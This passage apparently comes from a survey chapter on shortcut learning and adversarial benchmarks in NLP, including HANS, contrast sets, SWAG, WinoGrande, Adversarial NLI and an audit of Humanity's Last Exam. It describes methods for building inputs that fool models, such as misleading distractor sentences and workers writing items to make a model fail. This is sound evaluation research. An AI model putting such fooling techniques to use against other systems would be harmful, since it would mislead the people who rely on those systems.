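Niven and Kao were suspicious because the task seems to need knowledge that nobody had given the model. They found that the word "not" was a cue to the right answer. In 64% of items, it appeared in just one of the two warrants, and that warrant was right 61% of the time. When they hid the claim and the reason, leaving no argument to understand, BERT's best run still scored 71.2%.

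The explanation for the remaining six points is weaker. Adding back only the reason raised the best score by about four points, and adding back only the claim raised it by two, for a total of six. But these are the best scores from many runs. Adding the reason lowered the median score from 67.5% to 57.4%, so the matching total may be a coincidence.

Niven and Kao's balanced test is much more convincing. By design, the wrong warrant in each item always supports the opposite claim, so they could make a mirror image of every item by negating the claim and switching the correct answer. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, for example, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. A model that uses only the warrants will choose the same one in both versions, so it will score exactly 50% on the pair.

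On the balanced set, BERT's best run scored 53.3% and its median run 50.5%. Niven and Kao say that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension, which seems right for this model, trained on 1,210 arguments. They did not test people on the balanced set, so we can't calculate an excess drop, although half of the set is the original items and the negated items call for the same reasoning.

### Sentences that distract

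Balancing works when every item has a natural opposite, but questions about a passage don't have one. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) instead added a misleading sentence to SQuAD passages and left the questions and answers unchanged.

One example starts from the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" A program replaces key words with opposites or closely related words, so the question is now about NBC and foreign television. It then picks a fake answer of roughly the right type, "Central Park", and combines the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowdworkers independently correct the grammar, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that would contradict the right answer. The surviving sentence, which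 shares many words with the original question but answers a different one, goes at the end of the passage.

In the milder test, the program adds one of the approved sentences at random. In the harsher test, it tries all of them (up to five) on the model and keeps whichever does the most damage. Jia and Liang tested 16 published models and also gave the questions to crowdworkers, taking a majority vote of three:

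| Passage | Models, average F1 | People, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| Random distractor | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| Worst distractor | 36.4 | 79.5 |

Most of the 13.1-point human drop on the harsher test comes from the scoring. If five groups of people answer the same question and only the worst answer counts, someone will probably make a mistake, even if the passages are identical. Jia and Liang therefore regard the random distractor as the fairer comparison. The choice hardly affects the excess drop, which is 25.4 points with a random distractor and 25.9 with the worst one.

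Models and people also made errors for different reasons. Among four models examined more closely, 96.6% of the new mistakes were answers taken from the added sentence, compared with 27.3% for people. The models were more often right when the question repeated a run of words from the original passage, as one would expect if they were matching words. Of the questions that one model still got right, 41.5% shared four consecutive words with the passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong.

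Jia and Liang tested whether a model could learn to ignore the distractors by retraining one on passages that contained them. Its score on the harsher test rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the distractor to the beginning of the passage and used different fake answers, the score fell to 39.2, about five points above that of the model without the extra training. The retrained model had apparently learned another shortcut, which was to ignore the last sentence and a few familiar fake answers.

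### Three rules for not reading a sentence

Jia and Liang's distractors show that something like word matching was going on, but they don't pin down the rule. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started with three specific rules that a model might use for natural language inference. They then built a challenge set called HANS on which each rule would be right half the time and wrong half the time. BERT, fine-tuned on MultiNLI, scored as follows:

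| Rule: the premise entails... | Example where the rule is wrong | BERT when the rule is right | BERT when the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap) | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words (subsequence) | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
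| any complete phrase or clause in it (constituent) | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

BERT had scored 84% on MultiNLI's test set. Three other models scored even lower than BERT on most of the misleading items, between 1% and 11%. Guessing would score 50%, since HANS has only two possible answers, that the hypothesis follows or that it doesn't. As with the word-only model in the film-review example, a score far below chance is strong evidence that a model is following a wrong rule.

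MultiNLI has few training examples that would push a model to learn something better than the lexical overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 in which the rule gives the right answer and only 261 in which it doesn't. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, so a model could handle them by adding a second crude rule about negation and keeping the first.

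The researchers tried to avoid introducing other difficulties. A program filled each of 30 sentence templates 1,000 times with ordinary nouns and verbs, chosen to make every sentence plausible. It used only verbs that had appeared in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the training data.

People found HANS fairly hard. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, even after the researchers excluded 105 of 200 participants for failing simple control questions. Crowdworkers from the same platform had scored 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists who had not heard of the project scored 97%. Some of the sentences resemble ones that readers misread in psychology experiments. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people will say that Jerry played the violin.

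But people's mistakes did not fit the pattern the rules predict. Crowdworkers scored 75% when the hypothesis followed from the premise and 77% when it didn't, while BERT scored about 97% and 12%. The excess drop therefore depends heavily on which items are included. Over the whole of HANS, BERT scored about 55%, and its excess drop relative to the crowdworkers was about 13 points. On the misleading half alone, the excess drop was about 57 points.

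McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 HANS-like sentences to the training data, none of which appeared in HANS itself. BERT's score on HANS rose to 100% in every category, and its MultiNLI score stayed at 84%. So the architecture was capable of doing the task, and BERT could drop the shortcut without losing accuracy on the standard test, which is consistent with the argument about underspecification.

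The extra training partly taught BERT another set of narrow rules. When the researchers left some of the 30 templates out of this training, BERT sometimes still did well on them. It went from 22% to 98% on sentences like "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker", which doesn't guarantee that the lawyer saw anyone. But it got much worse on another template, with sentences like "The authors were supported by the tourists", which does entail that the tourists supported the authors. BERT had always got such items right, but after extra training in which every passive sentence of this kind came with a conclusion that didn't follow, it got none right.

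### Small edits that change the answer

HANS tests three rules with artificial sentences. Researchers who don't know which shortcut to look for can start from a dataset's real test items instead. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, asked experts on ten datasets, usually the people who made them, to edit test items slightly so that the correct answer changed. One item asks which of two events in an astronaut's career came first, and changing "once" to "before" reverses the answer. In another, the editors made a negative film review positive by describing the jokes as "hilarious" and saying the effort pays off. An original item and its edited versions form a contrast set.

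This is close to the opposite of Jia and Liang's method, which changes the text and keeps the answer. The editors also did not check their edits against a model, so that the examples would not reflect one model's quirks. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, and 1,000 items took about a week of work.

Models scored lower on the edited items in all ten datasets, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points. For four of the datasets, the researchers tested themselves on at least 100 original items and 100 edited ones, making sure that nobody answered items they had written:

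| Dataset | Task | Model, before and after | People, before and after | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 → 84.2 | 94.3 → 93.9 | 9.2 |
| Perspectrum | Does a statement support a claim? | 90.3 → 85.7 | 91.5 → 90.3 | 3.4 |
| Quoref | Who or what does a passage refer to? | 70.5 → 55.4 | 95.2 → 88.4 | 8.3 |
| ROPES | Apply a passage to a new situation | 47.7 → 32.5 | 76.0 → 73.0 | 12.2 |

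These effects are much smaller than those on HANS, and the 3.4 points for Perspectrum could be noise because there were so few human answers. The largest drop, 25.7 points, was on a dataset of questions about numbers in a passage, which has no human score for comparison. The human answers came from the researchers, who knew these tasks far better than an ordinary crowdworker would.

Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of contrast sets in which a model gets every version right. This measure helps distinguish occasional mistakes from a fixed pattern of errors. The film-review model got 93.8% of original reviews and 84.2% of edited ones right. If its errors on the two versions were unrelated, it would get both right about 79% of the time. The actual figure was 77.8%, which suggests occasional mistakes.

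A program that works out the grammar of sentences gave a different result. It had to decide whether a phrase belonged to a verb or a noun. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", "with great urgency" describes the demanding. The program got 64.7% of the original phrases and 46.0% of the edited ones right. If its errors were unrelated, it would have gotten both versions right about 30% of the time, but it did so only 17.3% of the time. It tended to get just one version right because it gave the same answer to both, much as BERT did on Niven and Kao's balanced pairs.

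Gardner and colleagues say that their contrast sets can reveal gaps in a model's abilities but can't rule them out. A model that fails has a gap near the tested items, but one that passes may still have gaps that the editors didn't think of. HANS and distractor sentences have the same limitation.

### Deleting the nouns

All of these experiments used models built or fine-tuned for one task. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (November 2026) ran a partial-input test on eight large language models that answered from a prompt. They removed whole classes of words, such as nouns, from the premise and the hypothesis. In earlier tests like this, fine-tuned models had kept much of their accuracy on text that people found difficult or impossible to label.

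A model's success on these damaged items is suspicious because people can't answer them, whereas on the other tests the warning sign is a model failing where people succeed. The model may recognise the item because of contamination, or the damage may have left a shortcut cue in place.

To compare models with different starting scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measured how much of its margin over guessing each model kept:

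$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{s_{\text{damaged}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c}$$

Here $s$ is a model's score and $c$ is the chance level, which is one third for a task with three labels. Removing the nouns from MultiNLI lowered OLMo 3 32B's score from 90.8% to 73.3%, so its $R$ was 70.

Damaged text makes many models overuse one answer, so the researchers had to correct for this. With the nouns removed from the text, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 87% of the MultiNLI items, up from 52%. On raw accuracy, it kept only 22% of its margin over guessing, but it kept 49% after the researchers removed its constant bias toward one label. They had to use raw accuracy for models whose providers didn't reveal the scores behind the answers.

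The seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their margin on MultiNLI. The same models kept 14% to 29% on ANLI, a newer inference dataset whose writers had tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, had a smaller drop, from 43% on MultiNLI to 38% on ANLI.

Memorisation doesn't explain the gap very well. The OLMo models' training data are public, so the researchers could search a closely related collection for the text of the test items. They found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of MultiNLI's, although the models were more robust on MultiNLI. The models were also no more robust on items whose premises turned up in the search than on other items. Seven of 80 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, some in each direction, and chance alone would produce about four. But the search would have missed paraphrases.

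The evidence for shortcuts is better. When the researchers removed nouns, the three models that held up best on MultiNLI lost less accuracy on items that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the others. The models lost more accuracy on those solvable items when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which deletes words like "not" and "never".

For a cleaner test, the researchers produced 368 new items that none of the models could have seen. Most of the premises came from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, either in the style of MultiNLI or under instructions to avoid the known cues. Negation words appeared in 39% of the MultiNLI-style contradictions and in none of the cue-free contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those whose labels matched the intended answer.

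| Margin over guessing kept | MultiNLI-style items | Cue-free items |
|---|---|---|
| Without nouns (eight models) | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Only nouns and verbs left (seven models) | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Every model that the researchers tested in both conditions showed the same reversal. Since the items were new, the models can't have memorised them. The main weakness is that the two groups of items also differ in other ways. For instance, the cue-free hypotheses are longer. In addition, only one volunteer labelled each of most items, and that volunteer was not a native English speaker. The researchers kept only items on which the volunteers agreed with the intended answer, so there is no independent human baseline.

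A model can still answer well without part of its input because it knows the subject, rather than because the dataset contains a shortcut. In another test, five models answered yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, without their evidence passages. They kept 64% to 89% of their margin over guessing, on a measure that ignores any general preference for "yes". The wording of the questions gave away almost nothing and the researchers found no sign of memorisation, so the models most likely knew the biology.

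A high score on damaged text could come from a shortcut, from memory or from relevant knowledge, and researchers need further tests to tell which. The score doesn't prove understanding, because the words that a reader would have to understand are missing. It doesn't prove memorisation either, because models also score highly on damaged items that no model has seen.

### A cue that nobody has to use

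As with single-word artifacts, a successful hypothesis-only test shows only that a shortcut is available, not that a given model uses it. The test uses a separately trained classifier, and a model that reads both sentences properly could get the same score on the full task as one that uses the shortcut.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's classifier could solve 54.3% of MultiNLI from the hypothesis alone, so the dataset contained cues to the answer. When the nouns were removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the items with these cues than on the others, while the other three models accessed through a provider showed no reliable difference. On the new MultiNLI-style items, the same four models held up better where the cues were present. They seem able to use such cues without always depending on them. With the text intact, all eight models scored between 93% and 98% on the cue-free items, so they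 could evidently draw the inference without the cues.

The useful tests of whether a particular model relies on a cue are those in which the cue points to the wrong answer. BERT's 4% on HANS is this kind of evidence, while its 71.2% on warrants alone is only a reason to investigate further.

### Old failures, new models

Even a well-founded claim about a model goes out of date. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Samuel Bowman, who had helped to create SNLI and was also one of the researchers behind the hypothesis-only study of it, objected to the way his field cited such results. Researchers kept presenting the failures of old models as failures of current ones. His main example was Jia and Liang's paper. He quotes an award-winning article from 2020 that used it as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although Jia and Liang's models predated the pre-training methods that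 had since transformed the field. Later models had done much better on the same test:

| Model | Year | Original F1 | Worst distractor | Random distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (ensemble) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

On the harsher test, model scores fell about 29 points more than Jia and Liang's human scores did. Two years later, in 2019, the difference was about 7 points.

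Some of the delay is inherent in research. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing pre-trained models, and found that none studied a model released after summer 2019 and five studied only BERT. Anyone reading the literature would therefore compare the successes of the newest systems with the weaknesses of much older ones. He accepts that hype is also a problem, but worries that researchers who understate what models can do will lose credibility when they warn about real harms, and will leave people unprepared for more capable systems. He proposes that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is well behind the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a similar model.

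HANS has the same problem today. *UNMASK* (August 2026) reports that BERT with ordinary training scores between 1% and 10% on the misleading items and 52% overall. This confirms the 2019 result and shows that the weakness doesn't depend on a particular training run. But BERT was almost eight years old, so the result doesn't show how the models people now use would perform. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) extended the test to prompted large language models, with 3,000 HANS items for each of the three rules, but those results are two years old, which is also a long time in this field.

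There seem to be no published HANS scores for the frontier models of late 2026. The high scores on Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's cue-free items make a collapse like BERT's look unlikely. But those items were not designed to put word overlap in conflict with the right answer, and the researchers suggest that the hosted models may still use overlap as a cue. Running HANS on a current model would be cheap, but a good score would need careful interpretation because the 30,000 items and their answers have been public since 2019 and may well be in the training data.

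## Datasets built from the items that models get wrong

Building a challenge set like HANS requires someone to guess the shortcut first, and contrast sets require experts to edit items by hand. Around 2018, researchers began using models to select the items. In adversarial filtering, a program removes or replaces items that a chosen model finds easy. In model-in-the-loop collection, people write questions while a model answers them, and the researchers keep the ones it gets wrong. Researchers can use either method without a theory of what the model is doing wrong, but the contents of the resulting test depend on which model they used to build it.

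### Swapping in harder wrong answers

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) used adversarial filtering to build *SWAG*, a test of everyday expectations. Each question gives a video caption and the start of the next one, and the solver picks the most likely of four endings. In one item, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano. In the right ending she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and in one of the wrong ones she sits on a bench as her sister plays with a doll.

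The right ending is the caption that really came next in the video. For the wrong endings, the researchers used a language model, because people who write wrong answers tend to leave cues, as SNLI's crowdworkers had. Machine-written text has cues of its own, which the filtering was meant to remove:

1. A small language model writes 1,023 possible endings for each question, and the program starts with nine of them.
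2. The program randomly assigns 80% of the questions to a training part and 20% to a test part.
3. It trains a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the test part, it looks for generated endings that the classifier easily recognises. It swaps two per question for others from the pool that the classifier finds more convincing.
5. It makes a new random split and repeats the process until the classifier stops getting worse.

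The classifier combined four simple models based on style, such as sentence length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. Crowdworkers then saw each real ending among five generated ones and chose the best two. The real ending was in their top two 73.7% of the time. The researchers dropped any generated ending that a worker had ranked best or called gibberish. The full set of 113,000 questions cost $23,000.

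The best model at SWAG's launch scored 59.2%, where guessing would give 25%. On a sample of 100 questions, a single crowdworker scored 82.8% and a majority vote of five scored 88%. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle cues probably remained, because they had filtered only on style. Later that year, *BERT* (2018) reported a score 27.1 points above the best launch model's and within two points of the five-person vote.

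### Rebuilding the test with stronger models

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), the team behind SWAG, then investigated in *HellaSwag* how BERT had scored so well. They trained and tested it on damaged versions of the questions. BERT scored 86.7% on intact questions and 74.8% when it saw only the four endings. Shuffling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than 10 points. With shuffled endings and no caption, it still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best model at SWAG's launch had scored on the full questions.

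They concluded that BERT had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. As with the hypothesis-only tests, the score on endings alone shows only that a strong cue was available.

The main problem was that the model that wrote SWAG's wrong endings hadn't produced enough convincing ones. When the researchers reran the filter with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on the original pool of endings never fell below about 75%, however many endings the program swapped. With endings written by GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, BERT's accuracy dropped below 30%.

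For the new dataset, HellaSwag, the researchers therefore used GPT to write the endings and the largest version of BERT to filter them. They also added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles. GPT could make more mistakes that people would notice in longer endings, but BERT also detected more of them, so the researchers settled on two sentences as a workable compromise.

At first, people got only 60% of the video questions right, because some of the generated endings were plausible. Crowdworkers rated the endings over several rounds, and the researchers replaced the generated ones that seemed realistic. They then kept the 25,000 video questions and 45,000 WikiHow questions that people answered most reliably. On the finished set, a majority vote of five people scored 95.6% and BERT scored 47.3%. The model that had the best score on SWAG when SWAG was released scored 33.3%.

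Selection affected both sides of that 48-point gap. The filter kept endings that BERT tended to mistake for real ones, and the human checks kept questions that people agreed on. This is a sensible way to find questions that people answer better than a model does, but the gap doesn't measure how far BERT was behind people on ordinary text.

Some of the difficulty also depended on which model filtered the questions. When the researchers filtered WikiHow questions with a smaller version of BERT, a version about three times as large scored 63% on them. They estimated that without better algorithms or hardware, reaching the human score would take a billion hours of computing on one graphics processor. Algorithms and hardware both improved, and later models reached that score within a few years.

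### Deleting the predictable items

SWAG's method needs a large supply of machine-written wrong answers. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, a filter that deletes whole items instead. The researchers applied it to questions modelled on Winograd schemas, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Models had reached about 90% on versions of the original 273 problems, and the researchers suspected that hidden cues were helping.

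Crowdworkers wrote 77,000 such questions, and about 53,000 passed a check by three other workers. AFLite then worked as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions and discard those.
2. They run the other 47,000 through RoBERTa and record an embedding for each, a list of numbers that represents the question inside the model.
3. They train 64 simple classifiers to predict the right answer from the embedding. Each one learns from a different random sample of 10,000 questions and then predicts the answers to the rest.
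4. Each question gets a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. The program deletes the 500 most predictable questions, as long as their scores are at least 0.75.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until fewer than 500 questions qualify for deletion or fewer than 10,000 remain.

The filter left 12,282 questions. In one pair that it flagged, a monkey loved playing with balls but ignored some blocks because he found "them" exciting in one version and dull in the other. A model can answer by matching the pleasant word to the thing the monkey liked. Sakaguchi and colleagues count this as a cue, although a person would arguably work out the answer the same way.

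On the test questions, a majority vote of three crowdworkers scored 94.0% and RoBERTa scored 79.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. RoBERTa needed about 41,000 training examples to reach that score, most of which the filter had removed. When trained only on the 9,248 questions the filter kept, it did no better than chance.

AFLite also damaged a safeguard, the pairing of questions that differ by one word. A model that ignores that word can only score 50% on complete pairs, as on Niven and Kao's balanced set, but the filter often deletes one question from a pair. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the figure at slightly more than half. The 2022 paper adds that many of the questions are not true Winograd schemas, and that a later system reached 91.2% on the dataset without much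 progress in common sense. GPT-4 scored 87.5%, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) extended AFLite to other language datasets and to images. Its main argument for the method is that AFLite can remove cues nobody has identified. However, researchers may not know what else they have removed.

### Writing questions to fool a model

Filtering can only choose among existing items. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked people to write new ones aimed at a model's weaknesses. Each crowdworker saw a short passage and a target label, as in SNLI, and wrote a hypothesis to match. The worker then immediately saw the model's answer and its probability for each label. If the model predicted the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Workers earned a bonus when the model was wrong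 and other people confirmed the target label.

Two other workers checked each item that seemed to fool the model, and a third broke ties. The test sets contain only items that fooled the model and passed this check. After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and began again. The earlier rounds used only Wikipedia, and the third added news, fiction, speech transcripts and how-to guides.

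| Round | Model to fool | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | That model's test score | RoBERTa trained on all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 0.0% | 73.8% |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 19.3% | 48.9% |
| 3 | RoBERTa with more training | 17.5% | 8.6% | 20.4% | 44.4% |

The error rates are shares of everything the workers wrote, including their failed attempts. Guessing would score 33% on the test sets.

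Many of the items are easy for a person. One passage reports that a biker collided with a lamppost, and the hypothesis is that the lamppost was stationary. The model labeled this neutral, while people judged that it follows from the passage. Other items are closer to riddles. One worker, given a passage about a 2004 remake of a 1978 film of the same name, wrote "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old". The label is entailment, which was correct in 2019 if the title refers to both films, but is now out of date.

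The workers' tactics changed as the models changed. Reasoning about numbers, such as dates and ages, was involved in 38% of the first-round items that the researchers examined, but in far fewer of those from the third round. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, later labelled all three development sets by type of inference to show which types were hardest for models.

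The method left some cues in the hypotheses. A version of RoBERTa given only the hypotheses scored 46.3% in round 2 and 42.8% in round 3, well above chance and within three points of the version also given the passage. Nie and colleagues interpret this small gap as a sign that the items were hard, since adding the passage barely improved the model's accuracy.

The paper includes no separate human baseline. Individual checkers agreed with the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time, about the same as for SNLI and MultiNLI. But an item entered a test set only if two checkers agreed with its label, so we can't infer from those figures how well new people would do.

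*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a public website with four tasks. People trying to fool the models there often succeeded, with confirmed error rates from 33.2% for natural language inference to 43.9% for hate speech. These rates don't measure how often the models fail on ordinary text. The platform's organisers also caution against comparing the tasks, because the models and interfaces differed.

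The hate speech project gives the best evidence that the process can improve a model. Trained analysts wrote examples over four rounds, with retraining after each. They also made small edits to about half of the later entries that reversed the correct label, much as in a contrast set. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate diagnostic test suite, and beat the models in the original HateCheck paper.

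### Random and systematic errors

BERT's 0.0% in the first round was guaranteed, and so not really a measurement, because the researchers put an item in the test set only if that same model had got it wrong.

Suppose a model answers 90% of a 10,000-item test correctly, and a researcher keeps the 1,000 items it missed. If its errors are random, with a 10% chance of missing any item on each attempt, it will score about 90% on those items when it tries again. If its errors are systematic, so that it misses the same items every time, it will score 0%.

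Most models fall in between. Suppose a model always gets 5% of the original items wrong and gets another 5% wrong through random slips on the rest. It will then get half of the kept items wrong again and about 95% of the other half right, for a total of about 47%. In all three cases, the model was equally accurate on the original test.

Comparisons with other models are even less fair. If a second model also scores 90% on the original test but its errors are unrelated to the first model's, it will score 90% on the kept items. The first model will score 0% if it always repeats its mistakes, so two equally good models will be 90 points apart.

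Adversarial NLI's later rounds were less extreme, because the researchers trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random seeds and tested each attempt against a randomly chosen copy. These copies still scored 19% to 20% on the test sets, well below chance, so they must have shared many mistakes. XLNet, a different model trained on the same data, did not share all of them. It scored 6 points below the fully trained RoBERTa in the first round, which targeted BERT, but 2 and 4 points above it in the rounds that targeted RoBERTa.

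### How wrong labels accumulate

A model can also be marked wrong because the answer key is wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 items are mislabelled, and a model gets 10% of the other 950 wrong, which is 95 items. If it never matches a wrong label, it will also be marked wrong on all 50 mislabelled items. A dataset built from all of the model's apparent errors will then have 145 items, of which about 34% are mislabelled.

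With $w$ for the share of wrong labels and $e$ for the model's error rate on sound items, the mislabelled share of the kept items is

$$\frac{w}{w + (1-w)e}$$

The share of wrong labels grows as the model improves. A model that errs on 2% of correctly labeled items would leave a set in which 72% of the labels are wrong, and a perfect model would leave only wrong labels.

Checking labels helps a great deal. If reviewers in the first case catch nine of every ten wrong labels and discard no sound items, 5 mislabelled items remain among 100. Adversarial NLI needed such checks, because checkers confirmed 62% of the apparent model errors in the first round and only about half in the next two. An expert still found afterwards that 3% to 4% of the items were ambiguous or had debatable labels.

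Some items are contentious even when the checkers agree. In one, a man filling in a survey gives all the information he feels comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave "some of the information". The writer and both checkers called this a contradiction, because people usually say "some" to mean "not all". A logician would call it an entailment, so some people would dispute marking a model wrong for that answer.

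### Eighteen models as filters

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined how much these effects matter on real datasets in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They ran AFLite on four datasets: MultiNLI, SNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They used each of 18 models in turn as the filter, then tested all 18 on the items that remained. The models ranged from one that scored 60.2% on MultiNLI to a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa that scored 90.8%.

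A modified version of AFLite trained its simple classifiers only on training items, then used those classifiers to remove easy items from the evaluation set. In most cases, the first pass removed more than half of the evaluation items.

Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models had scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI evaluation set. After filtering with the strongest DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives 33%. Accuracy fell less on the commonsense sets, and most models stayed far above chance. Phang and colleagues suggest that those tasks were harder for the models to begin with, so the simple classifiers were worse at identifying easy items.

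The models' ranking depended on the choice of filter, especially on MultiNLI and SNLI. The filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or the items may be so hard that every model is close to guessing. On the filtered MultiNLI set, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few lucky answers could move a model up several places.

When models were tested on sets that they had been used to filter, almost every model dropped in the ranking, often by several places, and none rose. The only models that did not drop were the weakest, which were already at the bottom. Luck does not explain these drops. As in the invented example, the test was unfair to the model used to filter it.

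MultiNLI comes with five people's labels for each evaluation item, so the researchers could also check how often people agreed about the items that survived:

| Model used as the filter | Annotator agreement on the remaining items |
|---|---|
| None (full set) | 88.5% |
| Weakest of the 18 | 87.2% |
| BERT-Base | 81.3% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4% |
| Strongest DeBERTa | 73.2% |

MultiNLI included an item only if at least three of its five annotators agreed on the label, so average agreement can't fall below three. On average, about 4.4 annotators agreed on items in the full set and 3.7 on items in the most heavily filtered set. SNLI showed the same pattern. Low agreement can mean that an item is difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

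Disagreement among people explains only part of the models' drop. Agreement, a rough substitute for a human score, fell by 15 points, while the strongest model's score fell by at least 45. The difference of at least 30 points is hard to interpret because the items were chosen using a partly trained copy of the same model.

Phang and colleagues found similar signs in Adversarial NLI and in a reading test that people wrote to fool particular models. Models not trained on Adversarial NLI mostly scored at chance in rounds 2 and 3, except for the largest DeBERTas, and RoBERTa scored clearly below chance. The researchers are more cautious here because they had only two such datasets. All their models date from 2021 or earlier, but the selection problem does not depend on a model's age.

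### Faulty questions in a recent exam

Recent tests also need checking. Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, has 2,500 expert-level questions, and its makers screened out questions that leading models could already answer. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited all 2,500. Subject experts judged each question, its official answer and the explanation behind it, using models' repeated attempts as further evidence. Other experts then repaired faulty items where they could do so without changing what the question was meant to test.

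The auditors accepted 668 questions as released, revised 1,143, and could not settle the status of the other 689. Some of the revised items had a fault only in the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. One fault that did affect scores was an official answer based on confusing a property of an algorithm with small rounding differences between computer chips' calculations.

| Model | Whole exam, before and after | Items with a corrected question or answer, before and after |
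|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |

Newer models have since replaced these, but their scores give a rough estimate of how common the faults were. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the corrected items and 10 points overall. If its score on the unchanged items stayed the same, the corrected items must make up about a quarter of the exam's text-only questions, the only ones compared here. The other two models' scores give similar estimates.

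The gains may be overstated. The auditors consulted models' answers when they looked for errors and proposed repairs, which may have tilted the new answer key towards what models tend to say. They also work at Alibaba, which makes some of the models they tested. The audit did not cover the questions that the exam's makers rejected because models answered them correctly, so it can't show how many of the faults came from the screening. Some may have arisen because expert questions are hard to write and check.

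The exam is also hard for people, since most questions require specialist knowledge. A low score therefore doesn't suggest that a model fails at something people find easy, as it would on HellaSwag or on Humanity's First Exam, a 2026 set of easy questions that some model had missed.

### Should researchers build tests this way?

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue against building datasets from the items that models get wrong. They agree that the usual benchmarks were broken, because unreliable models scored so highly that better ones had no room to stand out. But they say that building a test to defeat current models guarantees low scores without measuring the intended ability any better. They want better-designed datasets with more reliable labels, enough items, and more care over social bias.

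Kiela and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that the worst case matters more than the average one when people rely on a system for something critical. They accept that the text may be unnatural and recommend mixing in ordinary data. In their sentiment project, workers who edited a sentence from a real review wrote more varied examples than workers who started from nothing. They suggest using several models with different designs to make a test less dependent on one model, but concede that nobody can allow for models that don't exist yet.

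Cost is another objection. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.64 for MultiNLI and $0.50 for SNLI. Kiela and colleagues reply that a harder test may last longer and so cost less in the long run.

The evidence for using these datasets to find weaknesses and collect training data is stronger than the evidence for using them to rank models. When Nie and colleagues added their new data to RoBERTa's training, its score on a separate test of numerical reasoning rose from 62.1% to 80.6%, while its SNLI and MultiNLI scores hardly changed. But it showed almost no improvement on tests of negation and word overlap. Phang and colleagues report that, in other studies, training on such data improved results on other adversarial tests but worsened them on text from new sources, though many successive rounds gave better results. *Dynatask* (2022) lists both lines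 of research among the projects that grew out of Dynabench.

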